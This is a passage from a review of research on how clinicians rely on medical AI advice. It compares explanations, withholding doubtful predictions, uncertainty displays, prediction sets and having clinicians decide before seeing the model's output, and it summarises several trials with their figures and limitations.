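The researchers also gave the harder task to 320 medical students and found more "deferential" participants among them than among the physicians. But they counted anyone as deferential who was right only when the network was right, which could include a student who ignored the network and wrote down her own wrong diagnosis. The difference may therefore partly reflect how much dermatology each group knew, so it doesn't clearly support the researchers' conclusion.

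Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with a diagnosis and no explanation. Their accuracy rose by about 8 points less with written reasons than with the diagnosis alone, but the interval runs from about 21 points less to 4 points more. Written reasons may have helped physicians in another way, since their confidence matched their accuracy better with written reasons than without any help from the model.

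Physicians were also less resistant to the advice when they saw it before forming their own opinion. The share counted as deferential rose most, by 19 percentage points, when the advice came with written reasons. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

### Deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025, that tested whether training protects physicians from a language model's mistakes. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The course covered how language models work, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output, according to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*.

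Each physician worked through six invented cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. The researchers inserted clinically significant mistakes into the advice for one group and gave the other group advice without errors. About 70% of participants consulted the advice. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers. Physicians exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower, even though they were free to ignore it and had learned how to evaluate it.

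The trial is good evidence that a short course doesn't make wrong advice harmless. But it doesn't show how much of the difference between groups came from overreliance, because no group worked without the model. Suppose, for illustration, that physicians would score 70 points alone and 80 with correct advice. If the group given faulty advice noticed every mistake and ignored the advice, it would still score ten points below the group given correct advice, even though nobody was misled. The citation study avoids this problem because it recorded each physician's own answer first.

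### More agreement without better judgement

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested the effect of written reasons on 240 adults in Germany and Austria who were not clinicians. The participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave them advice that was right for 75% of the cars, and half of them also saw its written reasons.

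Participants followed correct advice 74.6% of the time when it came with written reasons and 69.9% of the time when it didn't, a statistically significant difference. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with reasons and 40.0% without. This difference was not significant, so the reasons may have had no effect on how often participants caught errors, or a small effect in either direction. Participants made more correct decisions overall with reasons, but mainly because they agreed more often with a model that was usually right.

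The used-car result resembles what happened to the lay people in the melanoma experiment and the pattern in several of the earlier studies of explanations. It may apply less to physicians, who know far more about diagnosis than most people know about used cars.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two assessments, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. This made participants follow correct advice more often and reject wrong advice less often. The effect appeared when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A clinician who reads that the X-ray and the blood tests both point to pneumonia could easily make the same mistake of trusting advice more because two assessments agree, especially if one model produced both.

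## Do uncertainty displays, abstention or forced reflection work better than explanations?

A hospital can try to protect clinicians from wrong predictions without explaining the model. It can hide the predictions most likely to be wrong, show how uncertain each prediction is, or have clinicians form their own opinion before they see the prediction.

### Withholding doubtful predictions

Selective prediction shows the model's output only where it is likely to help. The clinician makes the other decisions without it, so a wrong prediction can't mislead them in those cases. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, compare a model that abstains to a doctor who asks a colleague about an unusual case, and argue that medical models need a way to output "I don't know".

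Developers can build such a rule by putting a cost on each result. A correct prediction costs 0, a wrong one costs 1, and a withheld one costs α, a number between 0 and 1. If the model's preferred answer has a probability p of being right, showing it costs 1 - p on average, so the software withholds it when:

1 - p > α

With α at 0.2, the software would show a diagnosis that is 90% likely to be right and withhold one that is 65% likely.

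Learning to defer also takes the clinician's accuracy into account. Suppose a model reads 70% of blurred X-rays correctly. If radiologists read 80% of them correctly, the software should leave those images to the radiologists, but if they read only 60% correctly, it should show the model's prediction.

Both rules need accurate probabilities. A network that has learned the chest-drain shortcut can assign a high probability to a wrong prediction, and the software will then show that prediction.

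Kompa and colleagues see abstention as a signal that a person should take a closer look, and say the software could still show the model's output.

### The assumption behind the simulations

Researchers usually evaluate selective prediction by simulation. They collect the model's answers and clinicians' unaided answers for the same past cases, then combine them, using the clinician's answer wherever the model would have withheld its prediction.

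In an invented example, the software shows its predictions for 80 of 100 patients and defers on the other 20. Clinicians get 72 of the 80 right. Clinicians working without a model got 12 of the other 20 right, so the simulated total is 84 correct decisions. This assumes that a clinician who reads "the model defers" decides as she would if the hospital had no model. If the message changes her decisions and she gets only 9 of the 20 right, the true total is 81.

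### What 259 clinicians did when the model deferred

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine American states. Several of the researchers had also worked on the JAMA trial of heatmaps, and the patients again had acute respiratory failure. This time the clinicians decided on treatments as well as diagnoses. They could give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, steroids for COPD, or any combination.

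Each clinician worked through nine written cases, the first three without a model. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's predictions and 134 to see only some of them, an approach called selective prediction. The software withheld at least one prediction in three of the six cases. In place of a withheld prediction, the second group saw the message "the model defers to you", but they still saw the predictions for the patient's other conditions.

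The withholding rule used the known diagnoses. It withheld 28 of the model's 135 predictions, and only about one in ten of those 28 was correct. The researchers withheld the few correct ones to make the rule more realistic. Both groups could see the other 107 predictions, which were 91% accurate, so some wrong predictions were still shown.

The table covers only the decisions for which the software would withhold the prediction:

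| Result | Working alone | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level of clinicians working alone, but it did not reduce missed treatments, which were as common as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. The rise in missed treatments, from 31% for clinicians working alone to 42% with predictions withheld, was statistically significant. The drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% between the same two groups was not. The main analysis compared each group only with clinicians working alone, so it did not test the improvement in accuracy from 50% with wrong predictions to 55% with predictions withheld.

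This matters because, as Jabbour and colleagues point out, undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in acute respiratory failure, where a delay in antibiotics can be dangerous.

The trial's withholding rule was nearly ideal, and about nine in ten of the predictions it withheld were wrong. Clinicians still missed more treatments on those decisions than they did alone, so a poor rule doesn't explain the result. The likely cause is how they responded to the message. A real hospital's software doesn't know the diagnosis, so it will show more wrong predictions and withhold more right ones than the trial's rule did.

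The researchers suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or they may have focused on the predictions still on the screen. For example, a doctor who saw a high score for heart failure might have given diuretics and thought less about pneumonia. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the model deferred.

Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, and by 2 points among the 78 who had. This may mean clinicians learn to interpret a deferral correctly with experience. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference for statistical significance.

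The trial was also limited by being an online survey, since clinicians may behave differently when a real patient could come to harm. Everyone did the unaided cases first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison with working alone. The researchers had named diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome in advance, but the published analysis concentrates on treatment. They report that the results for diagnosis followed the same pattern.

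Withholding predictions seems to have recovered about 5 of the 12 points of accuracy lost, compared with about 2 of 11 for heatmaps in the JAMA trial. The comparison is rough because the trials measured different decisions and the withholding rule had access to the answers.

The result may also not apply to software that withholds all its output on a case. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a wildlife conservation task in which people saw either the whole prediction or none of it, and deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions. Withholding only part of the output may mislead people more than withholding all of it.

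### Do medical language models abstain when they should?

Language models can output a refusal instead of an answer, so a hospital might hope to use them without a separate rule for withholding answers. In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,048 anonymised notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. Two psychiatrists had judged whether each note contained enough information for a diagnosis, and a third settled their disagreements.

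The researchers gave the models the complete notes and told them to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. Most models still gave a diagnosis for more than 60% of the notes with insufficient evidence, and one did so for more than 90%. Mistral-3.1-24B gave fewer of these unsupported diagnoses, but it also abstained on nearly 60% of the notes that contained enough information. Models trained for medicine did no better than general ones.

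In a second test, the models received each note in stages, beginning with the patient's symptoms. At any stage, a model could give a diagnosis, ask for more information or abstain. When the instructions didn't mention asking, GPT-5.4 asked for more information at the first stage in only about a quarter of the cases that needed it, and two other models did so in fewer than 10%. Diagnoses made before the psychiatrists considered the evidence sufficient were less accurate than later ones. Telling the models to ask or abstain reduced these early diagnoses, but it also left many patients without any diagnosis.

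The exact rates are uncertain because the notes came from one hospital and the psychiatrists agreed that only 9% of them were insufficient. They initially disagreed about another 10%, so even experts found it hard to say when a model should abstain.

Newer models also disagree about when to give a diagnosis. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested three models on 50 artificial patients, showing them 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each patient's information. The models could give a diagnosis, request one more piece of information or refer the patient to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 situations, at least two models chose different actions. Even with all the information, Qwen 3.8 asked for more for half the patients, while Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis for 92%.

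Yang and Wu also compared Qwen's choices with those it made in a simpler version of the task, where it could only diagnose or abstain. The full task's extra options prevented some wrong diagnoses but also some correct ones. Neither study tested how clinicians respond when a language model abstains, but both show that these models fall far short of the nearly ideal rule in the trial of 259 clinicians, and even that rule didn't prevent undertreatment.

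### Showing confidence to pharmacists

A hospital can show a doubtful prediction with a measure of its uncertainty instead of hiding the prediction. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 30 pharmacists, who checked whether the pills in a photograph matched the prescribed drug. Each pharmacist made 100 checks without a model and 100 with one.

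Half the pharmacists saw only whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The others also saw a histogram of 50 predictions for the same photograph, which was spread out when the model was uncertain. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model's advice was right 79% of the time, although its normal accuracy was over 98%. The table shows how often pharmacists made the correct decision:

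| Situation | No model | Advice only | Advice and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drug, model advises accepting it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, model advises rejecting it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong drug, model advises rejecting it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, model advises accepting it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

The last row shows the most dangerous situation, because a patient could receive the wrong drug. Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram acted as a safeguard here, but the evidence for this is very weak. Each pharmacist saw only two such photographs, so each group made 30 decisions. The percentages amount to 25 correct decisions with the histogram and 23 without it.

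Overall accuracy was slightly lower with the histogram (93.1%) than with advice alone (94.2%), mainly because pharmacists rejected more correctly filled prescriptions. The researchers consider an unnecessary second check better than a missed error, which is reasonable, but there could be many unnecessary checks for each extra error caught. If a pharmacy filled 1,200 prescriptions a week, 2% of them with the wrong drug, and the model's advice were nearly always right, the histogram would lead to about 60 more unnecessary checks and about one more caught error a week, based on the trial's figures.

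Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram made pharmacists more cautious, and so more likely to reject a drug whatever the model advised. This fits the first and last rows of the table, but not the second, where pharmacists with the histogram rejected the right drug less often. They may instead have given the model's advice less weight when the histogram showed uncertainty, as designers hope. The trial is too small to show which explanation is right.

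The pharmacists were faster with the histogram than with advice alone in all four situations, by about 0.3 to 1.9 seconds per check. The histogram group was also about seven years younger on average than the other group, which might account for some of the difference.

Clinicians may also like an uncertainty display without becoming better at finding errors. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed a model's outlines of diseased areas on MRI scans. When they could see where the model was uncertain, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45 seconds to 39. Higher trust and faster review are improvements if the outlines were right, but would be harmful if they were wrong.

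### The source of uncertainty

In *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021) found that the amount of uncertainty mattered less to clinicians than its source. The finding comes from interviews with five cardiac critical care clinicians at a children's hospital about a model that continuously estimates the risk of cardiac arrest in the next ten minutes.

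The clinicians wanted to know which measurements had changed the risk, and whether any were missing. Four of them said they paid less attention to a model's output when they knew of a problem with the data, such as a sensor that had fallen off the patient. A clinician can do little with the information that a model is 60% confident, but if she knows why the prediction is uncertain, she can often do something about it, such as reattaching a sensor or ordering a missing blood test.

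All five said they would check the patient again if the risk rose, however uncertain the prediction was. Displaying uncertainty would therefore not have changed their first response to an alarm, though it might have changed what they did next.

The design of the display affected what the five interviewees discussed. They first preferred a graph with a shaded band around the predicted risk, but then talked mostly about the risk itself. A less familiar graph, which varied the size of the marks to show uncertainty, led all five to discuss how the risk and its uncertainty were related. They distrusted a third version with fading colours because it reminded them of a faulty monitor. Five interviews can suggest designs worth testing, but can't show which one leads to better decisions.

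Fan (2025) similarly argues in *Position Paper* for combining explanations with uncertainty estimates. A surgeon, for example, might want to know whether a model is uncertain because of a flaw in the scan or because its training data included few patients like this one. The paper did not test such a display on clinicians.

### What can a doctor do with a prediction set?

A conformal prediction set lists the diagnoses that remain plausible, which could help a busy doctor focus on a few possibilities. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) question how much this helps her decide, using decision theory to examine what a rational person could do with a set.

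A prediction set doesn't show the doctor how likely each diagnosis in it is. In an invented example, one patient has an 80% probability of psoriasis and an 18% probability of melanoma, while another has 45% and 50%. With a cut-off of 15%, both get the set "psoriasis or melanoma". Calibrated probabilities would show that the second patient is far more likely to have melanoma, and the doctor could weigh that against the harm of a missed melanoma or an unnecessary biopsy.

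Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that sets are the best form of advice for someone who wants to make the worst possible outcome as good as it can be. A doctor with that goal would biopsy both patients. That may be right for melanoma, but taking this approach to every possible disease would lead to a great many tests.

The doctor may also have information the model lacks, such as that the patient's mole has changed in the past month. She must then decide whether it justifies choosing a diagnosis outside the set. She can't decide this from the promised 90% coverage, because it is an average over many patients. The trial of 259 clinicians is another reason for caution, because doctors may neglect a condition that the screen leaves out.

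### Deciding before seeing the output

Forced reflection means designing the work so that clinicians have to think for themselves before accepting a prediction. In the simplest form, they record their own diagnosis before seeing the prediction. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the model's predictions with the X-ray, and the others saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis, which they could then change.

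Radiologists who decided before seeing the model's predictions agreed with it less often than the other group did, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely changed their minds once they saw the predictions. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the model, and they found the model less useful. Deciding first didn't lengthen the task.

Radiologists who saw the model's predictions at the start were only marginally more accurate, because they accepted more of its mistakes as well as more of its correct predictions. Agreeing with it more should have helped them, since the model was more accurate than the radiologists. For findings that could threaten the animal's life, when radiologists saw the predictions made very little difference.

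Explanations often make clinicians agree more with a model, whether it is right or wrong. Deciding for themselves before they see the model's prediction seems to make clinicians agree less in both cases. Deciding first should therefore help where the model is often wrong and do harm where it is usually right.

Other results are mixed. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which physicians considered the advice more deeply and diagnosed more accurately when it came second. In the skin-disease experiment by Xu and colleagues, the order made little difference to physicians' final accuracy, although those who answered first resisted the advice more.

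Clinicians can also stick too firmly to their first answer. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* used the same two measures of reliance as the citation study. Dermatologists kept their own correct answer in 85.6% of decisions when the advice was wrong, but when they were wrong and the advice was right, they adopted it only 10.0% of the time. They corrected 139 answers and gave up 82 correct ones, so their accuracy barely improved. In the citation study, both rates were about 64%. A hospital that measured only resistance to wrong advice would prefer the dermatologists' way of working, even though they rarely used advice that would have corrected their mistakes.

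Reassessing a case may change a clinician's confidence more often than their decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then reassessed them with a model's output. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually becoming more confident. No group reassessed the mammograms without the model, so rereading alone may have caused some of these changes.

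### Interrupting or delaying

Software can save time by interrupting only when its prediction conflicts with the clinician's decision. Kim and colleagues tried this with 50 pharmacists on the same kind of pill-checking task. In one version, the pharmacists saw the advice from the start. In the other, they decided first, and the software interrupted only if its prediction differed.

The researchers measured how much the pharmacists' trust changed after each check. When the model wrongly objected to a correctly filled prescription, trust fell by about 2 points more on a 100-point scale if the objection interrupted the pharmacist. That is a small difference for one check, but a pharmacist who sees many false objections may start dismissing them all, as nurses do with sepsis alerts. Because the outcome was trust, the result doesn't show which version led to fewer errors.

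Another approach is to delay the model's output or show it only when the clinician asks. Fogliato and colleagues review experiments in which a deliberately slow program, or advice available only on request, improved performance and reduced reliance on the model but took extra time. They point out that most of this research uses lay people, and that experts may respond differently because they have established ways of working. A 20-second delay would matter far more for a sepsis alert that recurs all day than for a single biopsy result.

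Software could also give the clinician reasons without an answer. Lester and colleagues describe an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina that compared showing people a recommendation with an explanation before they decided, showing them both after they decided, and showing them only an explanation. All three designs improved decisions, but people learned only from the third, where they had to work out the answer themselves instead of copying it.

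### Looking for evidence against a prediction

A clinician who has recorded a diagnosis may look mainly for signs that support it. Fogliato and colleagues mention this confirmation bias as one reason people rarely reverse a decision. They also cite a finding that people who do reverse a decision tend to regret it more, even when the outcome is better.

Asking the doctor for evidence against the prediction is meant to counter this. If a model predicts pneumonia, the screen might prompt her to name one finding that doesn't fit before she orders antibiotics. She might notice that the patient has no fever and has gained four kilograms in a week, which suggests heart failure. Unlike recording a first opinion, answering the prompt directs her to facts that could show the prediction is wrong.

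The same question could do harm when the model is right, because few patients fit the textbook description perfectly. A doctor who has to find an objection will usually find one, and may then withhold antibiotics from a patient who needs them. A fair test would have to count these errors, measure how long the question takes to answer, and check whether doctors still answer it thoughtfully after a hundred alerts.

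### Training on known failures

Training could teach clinicians where a particular model tends to fail. Lester and colleagues cite interviews in which pathologists said they judge a colleague's second opinion partly by knowing that person's strengths and weaknesses, and wanted to know a model equally well. Such training would be much more specific than the 20-hour course on AI that the physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken. Wrong advice still did harm in that trial despite the course.

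Jabbour and colleagues suggest that formal training might prevent the missed treatments in their trial, but they did not test this. A brief instruction was not enough. Before seeing any deferrals, every clinician in the deferral group had to confirm that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. They still missed more treatments than clinicians working alone.

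Practice with feedback may work better than a statement on a screen. The pharmacists in the study by Kim and colleagues found out after every check whether they and the model had been right. A hospital doctor may wait days to learn whether a patient had pneumonia, and may never find out if the patient moves to another ward. Training doctors to recognize a model's failures would therefore need past cases with known diagnoses, including some where the model was wrong and others where it deferred.
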